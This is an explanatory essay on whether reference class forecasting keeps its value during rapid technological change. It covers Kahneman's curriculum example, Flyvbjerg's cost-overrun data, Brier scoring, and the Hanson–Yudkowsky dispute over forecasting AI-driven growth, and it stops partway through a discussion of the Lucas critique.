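# Do reference classes lose predictive value during rapid technological change?

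## What a reference class is and how it can fail

Reference class forecasting is a way of estimating how something will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster uses the base rate, which is how often, or how much, something happened in that class, as a first estimate. A life insurer does this when it prices a policy from the death rate among people of the customer's age. The method relies on the new case coming from roughly the same process as the old ones, and rapid technological change gives reason to doubt that it does.

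The standard example is a curriculum project that involved no new technology. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half.

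He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert and a dean at the Hebrew University, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own written estimate had been as optimistic as the others', replied that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He ranked this team slightly below average. The members debated for a few minutes and carried on. They finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had moved abroad. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

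Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls the close match "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the method. Fox was working from memory, and one case can't validate a method. Kahneman claims only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and two years was far from it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of answering. The inside view is a forecast built from the details and causes of the particular case: the chapters written so far, the plan for the rest, a few months added for safety. The outside view is a forecast drawn from the record of a reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners of large projects, with three steps:

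1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the project at hand.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on enough projects.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The last step moves the forecaster's own guess toward the class average. The less closely such guesses have tracked outcomes, the farther it moves. Suppose the average for teams that finish is 8.5 years, the team's guess is 2 years, and past guesses correlated with results at 0.2. The corrected estimate keeps a fifth of the 6.5-year gap between guess and average, which gives 8.5 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 7.2 years. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would be the class average of 8.5 years.

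Base rates are therefore a starting point, and nobody in this literature proposes ignoring what is known about the case. Kahneman wanted forecasters to adjust from the class record, and Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average justified a forecast slightly worse than that record. Such an adjustment is a departure from the base rate. The dispute over technological change is mostly about when large departures are justified.

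### What else people call the outside view

The phrase "outside view" has wandered a long way from Fox's list of teams. In arguments about the future of AI, especially, people also use it for:

- extending a trend, such as the growth of world output
- combining several methods and weighting them by feel
- nudging an estimate to offset a bias they suspect in themselves or their circle
- deferring to expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
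- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a low probability that came from intuition

People also use "inside view" more loosely now, to mean a detailed causal model, a vivid act of imagination, or deference to a few trusted people. Some have called the same model of when advanced AI will arrive an inside view, and others have called it an outside view.

Several of these are sensible habits. But the evidence for the outside view comes from forecasts that used the records of similar cases, and a feeling that a claim is weird isn't based on such records. The evidence therefore supports the outside view only in the narrow sense of a forecast drawn from a reference class. Extending a trend does use data, so it is worth testing as a separate method under its own name.

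An analogy is weaker than a reference class because it compares the present case with cases that are too few or too different to give a rate. A rough test is whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Someone who finished their Christmas shopping late in nine of the past ten years has a reference class for this December. Arguing from five famous inventions that a sixth will follow the same course is an analogy, even if the argument includes a percentage.

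### The reference class problem

Even with good records, a forecaster has to decide which ones to use, because every case belongs to many classes. Kahneman's team was writing a curriculum from scratch, and Fox estimated that 40 percent of such teams failed. The team was also working under contract to a government ministry. Suppose, for illustration, that only 10 percent of ministry projects failed. The team's estimated chance of failing would then be 40 percent or 10 percent, depending on which class the forecaster chose.

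The usual rule, which *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to take the most specific class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be curriculum teams under contract to the ministry. Members of a narrower class resemble the team more closely, but there are fewer of them, and if the forecaster keeps narrowing the class, eventually only the team itself is left. The forecaster has to judge when a closer resemblance no longer justifies having fewer cases.

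The rule stops working when two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap. Suppose 20 of 50 curriculum teams failed, as did 20 of 200 ministry projects, and five teams were in both groups. These figures are consistent with all five having failed or none, so the failure rate in the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. On the view that follows Reichenbach, a forecaster in this position may draw no inference. *A Formal Solution* argues instead that a reasonable and informative estimate is often still possible. That seems right as a description of what people have to do, since the team still had to decide whether to go on. But any single estimate for the overlap requires an assumption that neither set of records contains.

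The same difficulty arises in real projects. In Flyvbjerg's database of transport schemes, actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail and 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels. Planners of an underground railway could justify using either figure, since the project involves both rail and tunnels.

The reference class problem arises for frequentism, which defines probability as a rate in a class and so has to name the class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also arises for versions of the classical interpretation, which counts equally possible outcomes; the logical, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim; the propensity view, which treats probability as a physical tendency; and the subjectivist, which treats it as a degree of belief. The subjectivist case matters for forecasters because they mostly think of their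 percentages as degrees of belief. If those beliefs are supposed to agree with observed frequencies, the forecaster still has to specify which ones.

Choosing between two reference classes is much less of a problem when cases repeat. An insurer with thousands of customers who fit both classes can count those customers' claims and find out which rate was wrong for them. Someone forecasting the effect of a new technology usually gets only one case, and its outcome comes too late to help.

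### Three ways a class loses predictive value

**The true rate can move.** Drift is a gradual change in the rate that a base rate estimates, such as the long rise in life expectancy, and a break is a sudden change. An eighteenth-century clerk could have forecast the next decade's smallpox deaths fairly well from those of earlier decades, but once vaccination spread, the same method would have forecast far too many. Forecasts can also change the rate. If an insurer forecasts few deaths in one class of customer and offers that class a low price, customers from another class switch to it, and the death rates in both classes change.

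New technology may leave a rate unchanged, though. Kahneman blames his team's delays on divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Better writing software would have sped up the drafting but prevented none of these problems. If such problems were why other teams took seven to ten years, that range would still mostly hold with the new software, but it would not if the cause was slow drafting.

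**There may be no true precedents.** Fox could think of quite a few earlier teams. But someone forecasting in 1950 when people would first land on the Moon had no earlier landings to count, only analogies such as exploration in general or big engineering programmes. Flyvbjerg, a strong advocate of the method, concedes that choosing a class becomes harder with "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that a forecast built on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. He replies that most projects are new only to the people running them and use well-known technology. That is a good defence of the method for tram lines, but a much weaker one when the forecast is about the unfamiliar technology itself.

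**A case may fit several classes with different base rates.** This is the reference class problem, and newer data don't solve it, because each rate can be accurate and stable. An early electric car was a new kind of car, and drivers replace cars slowly. It was also a battery-powered consumer product, and some of those have spread very fast. New technologies tend to fit more than one old category, so people who disagree about a forecast can each cite a reasonable base rate.

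### How to score a forecast

Whether a class has lost its predictive value depends on what a forecaster would have used in its place. Predictive value here means accuracy gained over a stated alternative, and for yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over many questions is the score, and lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

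Kahneman's team finished its book, so on the question "will this team fail?", a forecast of 40 percent scores 0.16, while the members' unspoken forecast of zero scores a perfect 0. The overconfident forecast scores better on that one question, but over ten such teams, four of which fail, the 40 percent forecast scores better on average. The table gives the average scores for that case and for a later period in which only one team in ten fails.

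| Forecast that a team will fail | Score when 4 in 10 fail | Score when 1 in 10 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent ("we will finish") | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 40 percent (the old base rate) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50 percent (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The current true rate | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In the first period, the base rate beats the hopeful forecast by 0.16 but the coin flip by only 0.01, so its value depends heavily on the alternative. In the second period, the old base rate's score improves from 0.24 to 0.18 because failures are rarer, which makes the questions easier. Yet it now does worse than the naive forecast of zero. Anyone who tracked only its score would wrongly conclude that the reference class had become more useful.

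In the arithmetic behind the table, a fixed forecast *p* has an expected score of *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)² when the true rate is *r*. The first term comes from chance and is the same for every fixed forecast. The second is the penalty for having the wrong rate, so the forecast closer to the true rate wins. An old base rate of 40 percent beats a forecast of zero until the true rate drops below 20 percent, halfway between them, so a badly outdated base rate can still be the better choice.

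A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. In a class where 40 percent of teams fail, someone who says 40 percent for every team is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one team from another. Suppose half the teams have a failure rate of 10 percent and the other half 70 percent. A second forecaster who can see which half a team belongs to is equally well calibrated, but gets a Brier score of 0.15 instead of 0.24 (lower is better). This improvement is the practical reason to prefer narrow classes, and to depart from the base rate at all.

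The main benchmarks for testing forecasts about technology are the no-change forecast and the trend forecast. The no-change forecast is that a quantity will stay where it is, or that an event that has not happened will not happen. The trend forecast is that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate. If a measure was 100 two years ago, 110 last year and 121 today, the no-change forecast for next year is 121 and the trend forecast, at 10 percent growth, is about 133. If the true figure is 130, the trend forecast is off by 3 and the no-change forecast by 9. If growth stops, the trend forecast is off by 12 and the no-change forecast is right. Ten years out, the two forecasts are 121 and about 314, and a mistake about whether the trend will hold far outweighs any other error.

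A trend can be measured against something other than time. In the experience curve, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the rate is 20 percent, an item that costs $100 after 1,000 have been built costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000, however many years that takes.

For rare events, the no-change forecast is hard to beat by much. If something happens in 5 percent of cases, always forecasting "never" earns an average Brier score of 0.05, where lower is better, and forecasting the correct 5 percent earns 0.0475. That difference is tiny, even though knowing the correct rate would matter a great deal to an insurer. Scores on a few dozen questions about unlikely breakthroughs therefore can't show whether a forecaster knew the right rate or simply said no every time.

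## The case for keeping base rates

Defenders of base rates accept that technology changes. They argue that forecasters are bad at judging how much a change matters to the case in front of them, and that the outcomes of past cases are a safer guide than that judgment. Kahneman and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo developed this view for business decisions, and Flyvbjerg took it to public works. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, applies it to world events, and the economist Robin Hanson applies it to the long-run future of the economy. Their argument rests on three premises:

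1. People overrate what is special about their own case.
2. Most past claims that "this time is different" have turned out wrong.
3. Some reference classes record human habits, such as optimistic planning, that new technology does not alter.

If these hold, anyone who says a new technology makes the old cases irrelevant should explain exactly what has changed. Until they do, the forecaster should still give the base rate most of the weight.

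### Why a case feels unique

Flyvbjerg describes an experiment on the first premise. When asked to rate their future performance, students entering a college expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of the others in their major. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and their peers' scores. This comparison lowered their average rating by 20 percent, but they were still overconfident.

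Professionals make the same mistake. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 information technology projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Managers rated 59 of the projects (27%) seven or higher. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger, on average. The researchers then searched 6,219 other projects for precedents for those 59, and found that in every case the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places, though nobody had yet used it in the Czech Republic.

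The researchers conclude that believing a project is unique causes the overruns, because managers who see no precedents don't learn from them. A survey can't establish that, since managers whose projects were in trouble may have been more likely to call them unusual. The search for precedents is better evidence, although it depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as similar.

Most of those projects probably used familiar software. Flyvbjerg (2021) describes a project with unfamiliar technology, the Apollo programme, in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. NASA's engineers first estimated its cost at $10 billion. The administration told them they had wrongly assumed that everything would work, and they came back with $13 billion. The administration raised that to $20 billion, and the programme finished on budget. Its leaders also refused to call Apollo exceptional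 because, they said, the basic knowledge and technology for the job already existed.

But the extra $7 billion was an allowance for things going wrong, and Flyvbjerg does not describe anyone calculating it from the costs of earlier programmes. So although Apollo is a good reason to distrust optimistic plans, it is only weak support for using base rates.

### Cost overruns over 70 years

The best evidence that optimistic planning persists through changes in technology comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects and were 28 percent higher on average. The errors did not shrink over the 70 years covered.

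Engineers moved from slide rules to computers during those decades, and planners spent heavily on better data and models. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2005) argues that if poor methods had caused the forecasting errors, the errors would have scattered around zero and shrunk as the methods improved. Instead, nearly all the types of forecast he studied were biased, and none improved. Rail lines attracted 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic forecasts were too high about as often as too low, but they had not become more accurate over 30 years either.

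Kahneman and Lovallo blamed low cost estimates on sincere optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed planners who understate costs to get projects approved. One engineer explained his low estimates by telling a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that both causes operate and that deception matters more when the political stakes are high. Better technology, such as an improved tunnelling machine, does not remove either cause.

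Other researchers doubt that bias is the main cause of overruns. According to *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, these critics attribute overruns mostly to complexity and uncertainty, and some have found estimators who were too pessimistic. If they are right, a technology that made building simpler would lower the base rate. A comparison across types of project suggests that this can happen. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) measured overruns in 11,011 projects, most of them completed this century, across 23 types. The table covers seven of the types.

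| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50 percent over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 16 | 34% | 25% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The figures for rail and roads are close to the 2002 figures of 45 and 20 percent, although the samples probably overlap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that their results held regardless of the year the projects went live. So the base rate within a project type has been fairly stable.

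Human habits can't explain all of the very large differences between project types, though, since solar farm planners are presumably about as optimistic as nuclear plant planners. The researchers attribute the differences to the fact that a solar farm repeats one factory-made part many times, while most nuclear plants are custom designs with more that can go wrong. So new technology can change a base rate if it changes how much damage an optimistic plan can do. A forecaster who had applied the rail figure to the first solar farms would have been far too pessimistic.

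Even a durable average can mislead when a few extreme overruns dominate it. Only 18 percent of the information technology projects went more than 50 percent over budget, yet the average overrun was 73 percent. If the other 82 percent had come in on budget, the worst 18 percent would have had to overrun by about 400 percent on average. One more extreme overrun could shift the average, so the share of projects that go badly wrong is a steadier base rate.

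Borrowing a reference class from an older technology has had mixed results. In 2004, a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg to help estimate the cost risks of dismantling nuclear power plants and storing their waste. Flyvbjerg knew of no country that had carried out such a programme. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the official proposed using the transport data as a minimum and raising it as experience accumulated. By the later figures in the table, decommissioning has overrun by 34 percent, well within the range for transport, while waste storage has overrun by 233 percent, five times the worst transport average. The borrowed figure was a good forecast for decommissioning but far too low for waste storage, and the transport data could not have shown this difference in advance.

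### Trials of the method

Planners apply a base rate for cost overruns by adding a percentage to their own estimate. For rail, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, a planner should add 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget, or 68 percent to cut the risk of an overrun to 10 percent.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a project plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management, which projects the final result from progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time. But the cost test used a single construction project, as Cantarelli and colleagues point out, and the advantage appeared only when the past projects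 were similar enough to it. Batselier and Vanhoucke later got a similar result with 23 construction projects.

Two researchers who studied 420 public buildings in Turkey found that base rates gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models that used the detailed estimates did better after it. The less a forecaster knows about a case, the more useful the reference class is. This favours base rates early in the life of a new technology, as long as a suitable class exists.

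The largest real-world test began in 2003, when the British government made the method compulsory for major projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large British transport projects approved after that date and 68 American ones whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. The British projects overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent in an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. Britain set its budgets so that projects had an even chance of meeting them, and 62 percent did. The American budgets were supposed to hold for 70 percent of projects but held for only 53 percent.

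Well-calibrated budgets could easily produce the British result of 24 projects out of 39, since 39 fair coin tosses would give 24 or more heads about one time in ten. The American shortfall is too large to explain by chance.

There are reasons to discount the drop from 38 to 5 percent. The earlier study covered public projects in general, while Park's covered only transport. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. A bigger budget may also encourage people to spend more, which would make the forecast look accurate without saving any money.

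In Park's figures, adding a typical overrun to every budget corrected the average error but left the differences between projects as large as before. Individual British projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 40 points, much the same as in the 258 projects from 2002.

A Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner went worse, missing its objectives even though its planners had used reference class forecasting (Themsen, *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, 2019). Themsen argues that the people and procedures behind an estimate bias it no matter how planners correct it. One project can't refute a method meant only to be right on average, but the mechanism is plausible. Critics in Cantarelli and colleagues' review warn that sponsors who expect an uplift can submit a lower initial figure.

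The same review covers a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using reference class forecasts to decide which ones to approve would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, with no gain in overall economic performance. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method because the existing forecasts were already accurate enough.

In all these trials, researchers forecast roads, railways, dams or buildings from earlier ones of the same general kind. The trials are good evidence that planners neglect available records, but the researchers didn't test whether those records still predict outcomes after a sudden change in technology. A 2017 review found no statistically validated experiments on this forecasting method outside engineering.

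### Sales and world events

Company sales offer a larger test, in a setting where industries rise and fall. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, built a separate reference class for each forecast from the records of 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a firm and a date, and collect all firms from a fixed number of preceding years.
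2. Rank them by similarity to the firm on measures such as past sales growth and profit margins.
3. Keep the most similar ones, at least 20 of them.
4. Use the spread of their later sales growth as the forecast.

Theising scored the forecasts for calibration. If the method works, actual growth should fall in each tenth of the forecast range about a tenth of the time. Past sales growth and past profit margins were good measures of similarity. Condensing a longer list of measures into a few combined ones improved the results by 38 to 71 percent, depending on the forecast horizon.

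The paper also compares these forecasts with professional analysts' estimates to illustrate how to spot a biased estimate. But the large test compares reference classes with each other, so it can't show that base rates beat analysts. The method also assumes that the relationship between a firm's past figures and its later growth stays roughly stable. Theising limits the errors from changes in that relationship by using only data from recent years, which excludes older cases that may no longer apply.

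An experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, which Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, supports matching cases closely. The researchers gave more weight to the cases most like the one at hand, instead of counting all members of a class equally. Their forecasts were better than those of regression models, which estimate the average effect of each measured feature.

For world events, the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead. From 2011 to 2015, it recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with an untrained group. The course taught people to look for comparison classes, but it also taught other lessons, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

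Karvetski and colleagues later analysed forecasters' written reasoning and found that the top forecasters used comparison classes more often than others and wrote more about the past. They were also better at weighing conflicting views, so using base rates may be a sign of a careful forecaster as well as a cause of accuracy. Most questions in these tournaments concerned fairly familiar kinds of political and economic events over months rather than decades, and few concerned unprecedented events.

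Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting it for the details of the case. The order matters because people tend to stay close to whatever number they think of first. Suppose 20 percent of ceasefires in some region last a year, and the parties to a new one have accepted foreign monitors. If monitors are twice as common in ceasefires that last as in those that collapse, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, and the forecast rises to 33 percent. Someone who began with a hopeful story about the negotiators might start at 70 percent and come down only to 60 after seeing the base rate.

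Tetlock's advice allows a larger departure from the starting rate. If monitors were 16 times as common in lasting ceasefires as in others, the same arithmetic would give 80 percent. But the advice assumes that the forecaster can find a starting rate and judge the strength of the new evidence, and a new technology can make both difficult.

### Claims that there is no precedent

Some defenders of base rates also apply them to the claim that a case has no base rate. They argue that people have often called their own case unprecedented and have usually been wrong, so a forecaster should doubt such claims.

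In online debates, some people make this argument about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. They group it with all earlier promises of eternal or very long life, every one of which has failed. They also group belief in a technological "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence, with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly failed too.

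The best objection is that the choice of reference class determines the forecast. Cryonics also belongs to the class of techniques for reviving people whom doctors would once have given up for dead, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and some of those work. The industrial revolution did bring a new world. If a class consists of attempts at something nobody has yet achieved, its success rate is zero by definition, as it was for powered aeroplanes in 1902. To learn how often claims of novelty fail, someone would have to list them without regard to how they turned out and count the failures. The search for precedents among 59 information technology projects was a count of this kind, but it provides little evidence about cryonics.

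A milder version of the case relies on the record of comparable novelties. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount a conference at which a participant called mobile texting a unique project, since nobody had foreseen its explosive growth. Others replied that the telegraph, telephone, radio and fax machine had come before it. The researchers argue that studying how these spread would have prepared the inventors for a slow start followed by rapid growth. They are probably right about the pattern of growth. But people remember these technologies because they succeeded, and a class without failures would predict success for any new gadget.

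Engineers estimating the cost of fusion power plants also have no past cases to use, since nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. This is a more convincing answer to the claim that a project is unique, because the costs of earlier novel projects are on record. The forecaster still has to decide which projects were equally new.

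Hanson uses a broader class. Individual inventions surprise people, but he argues that few disturb the larger trends. Powered flight, for example, did not raise the economy's trend growth rate. On this view, a forecaster who can't predict the next invention can still forecast total output from its past growth.

Economic growth has sped up before, and Hanson uses those accelerations as a reference class for forecasting the next one. He roughly estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years with industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would then double about every three weeks to three months.

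So keeping base rates doesn't always mean expecting little change. Hanson's forecast rests on two transitions, though, and the estimates for the earliest period are very uncertain. The two ratios differ almost fourfold, and a third could easily fall outside their range. By the test used earlier for telling a class from an analogy, this is closer to an analogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's longtime opponent on this question, makes the same complaint. Someone who counted only the industrial era of the same economic history would forecast another doubling in about 15 years, at least 60 times slower than Hanson's class implies.

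## The case that base rates fail when causes change

Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's growth forecast rests on a general claim that base rates are informative when the causes that produced the old cases will also produce the new one. If the causes have changed, he thinks the forecaster should reason about the new causes directly, even if that gives only a vague answer.

A commenter on *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* explained why base rates work. People group cases by features they can see, and in a good grouping the cases also share hidden features that decide the outcome. Nobody on Kahneman's team foresaw the divorces and illnesses that delayed the book, but similar troubles had presumably delayed the teams Fox remembered, so those teams' record already allowed for them. A base rate fails when cases still look alike but no longer share the hidden features.

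### Sleep, candles and Moon rockets

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented opponent. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. Since life and death are also opposites, he concludes that the living must come from the dead and that souls survive. Yudkowsky's Plato defends this as an outside view. When the opponent mentions a difference between death and sleep, Plato calls it special pleading, like a software manager's excuses for a late project. The opponent replies that a candle burns out and does not relight the next day. No amount of data on sleepers or candles could establish which of them a human life resembles.

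The opponent's main counterexample is engineering. Very few of the ways to put together metal, tubes and fuel would produce a machine that could land on the Moon, so the engineers who built a working lander must have picked out one of those rare designs before anyone had flown it. They had no record of whole landers, but they knew from long experience how each part behaved, and they calculated the rest. Plato objects that this still relies on the past. The opponent agrees, but points out that the engineers used a detailed model to combine records of parts, and did not rely on statistics about whole machines.

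Apollo's engineers could calculate a path to the Moon in advance, but their first estimate of the programme's cost was half the final figure. They had measured how the metal and fuel behaved, but had nothing as reliable for predicting how a huge organisation would perform under a deadline. A forecaster can therefore trust their physics and still use a base rate for their budget.

Later that year, Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, sorted forecasting problems into three kinds:

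- **Predictable parts.** Engineers can plot the first Moon rocket's trajectory, or check a chip design before anyone makes the chip, by calculating from the parts.
- **Many causally similar cases.** People are optimistic about projects such as textbooks, and unforeseen trouble is common. The forecaster should use the base rate and ignore the reasons why this time will be better.
- **Changed causes.** The forecaster should think through the new causes, draw only loose conclusions, and draw those only where the arguments lean heavily one way.

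The advice about textbooks is stricter than Tetlock's, since Tetlock adjusts the base rate for the details of the case.

Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, as an example of a trend whose causes could change. In 2008 he would not have bet against extending the graph to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines that think better and faster than engineers, because human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If designers thought a million times faster, he argued, progress ought to speed up, though he would not say by how much or whether growth would still be exponential. He also found it hard to think of a historical case in which this kind of reasoning had competed with plain extrapolation, so he had no track record to offer for it.

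### Telling a class from an analogy

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky uses the test described earlier, whether the new case is the odd one out. He also requires similar forces to be at work in every case.

A late textbook passes this test. Fox's teams differed in subject, staff and funding, and Kahneman's team was no stranger than the rest.

It is hard to judge whether past vaccines are a good reference class for a new one. Scientists developed the mumps vaccine in about four years in the 1960s, while others have worked on an HIV vaccine for decades without success. Almost any new vaccine fits within that range, but a forecast of "four years or more, or never" is not much help. The answer also depends on what is being forecast. In 2020, governments paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished, and companies overlapped the stages of testing. These changes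 removed some causes of delay, so past development times became a poor guide to speed. They did not change how the immune system works, so the failure rate of earlier candidates was still relevant to whether a given vaccine would protect people.

A forecast of the first powered flight depends on which features the forecaster compares. In 1902, flying machines and perpetual motion machines both had a long record of failure, with no successes. But commenters in the *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* debate pointed out that people had independent reasons to expect different results. Physics rules out perpetual motion, while birds are heavier than air and fly. This was a reason to think flight was possible, but not to predict when it would happen or that the Wright brothers would achieve it.

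### Disputes over the choice of class

When people disagree about something new, each side can usually find a reference class that supports the answer it already favours. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". His example is the question of what will happen when AI systems can improve themselves. One side counts the idea among failed prophecies of a new world and expects nothing to come of it. Hanson counts it among past accelerations of growth and expects a much faster economy. Yudkowsky offers his own class, the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, in which forecasters who expected continuity would have been badly wrong. He doesn't want anyone to rely on it. Whatever happens, he argues, someone will be able to say afterwards that the event resembled their class all along.

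The two men had already argued about this on a mailing list in 2005, under the title *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Hanson (2005) defended a reference class that he thought anyone could use, consisting of all predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. He said researchers could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky (2005) answered that no such list existed, so whoever compiled it would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on their thesis. He also asked why the class should not be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He would accept a class only if it was obvious before anyone had an answer in mind, ideally with statistics that someone else had already collected.

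Similar disputes arise over ordinary questions. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster asks how long North Korea's Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in the country is 68, but Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Another possible class is dictators of small countries. If the forecaster narrows it to those who have nuclear weapons and know how Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme, only Kim is left. The choice of class depends on a model of what might kill him, and a demographer and a political scientist will have different models.

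A commenter on that essay described a disagreement over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would be alive at the start of 2021. One forecaster began with a 0.3 percent chance of death, taken from mortality tables for American women aged 58, and thought 10 percent was implausibly high. The commenter thought this was the wrong class, because natural death was not the main risk. She survived, but that hardly settles the argument, because survival was only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate (99.7 percent) as under the higher one (90 percent).

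*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* includes two suggestions for handling a case that fits two reference classes: using only the past cases that belong to both, or checking which rule for choosing classes has worked best on past data. But two classes often share few or no cases, and a rule that worked on past data may not suit a case with new causes.

*The Outside View isn’t magic* makes a better suggestion, which is to find a model that explains the cases. Its example is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a minister wants to reward schools for better test scores. An opponent might compare this with the failed production quotas of command economies, and the minister might reply that central banks successfully steer by economic statistics. Knowing why targets fail settles the dispute. They fail when people who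 can manipulate the figure gain by doing so. Schools rewarded for test scores could gain by raising them without teaching better. The manager of a shoe factory would gain nothing by falsifying sales to influence interest rates, because those sales are such a small part of national output.

The current argument about AI also depends on a mechanism. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Their opponents, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would make the limits on those earlier technologies irrelevant. More data on electricity can't settle this disagreement, but evidence on how far AI can take over the work of improving AI could, and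 some of that evidence will arrive before the outcome is known.

### When people respond to the pattern

Economists have a more exact version of the argument, known as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised using statistical relationships from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and the relationships shift.

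His best-known target was the Phillips curve, the pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's account, a producer who sees the price of their own goods rise can't tell whether demand for those goods has risen or all prices have. They guess that it is some of each and produce more. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than people expected. With invented numbers, the relationship might be:

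output above normal = 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

When people expect 2 percent inflation, a year with 4 percent inflation brings output 1 percent above normal, and a year with none brings it 1 percent below. An economist who plots many such years will see a steady trade-off, in which each extra point of inflation comes with half a point of output. If the government then announces permanent inflation of 6 percent, extending the plotted line gives a forecast of output 2 percent above normal. But producers now expect 6 percent, so inflation matches their expectations and output stays normal.

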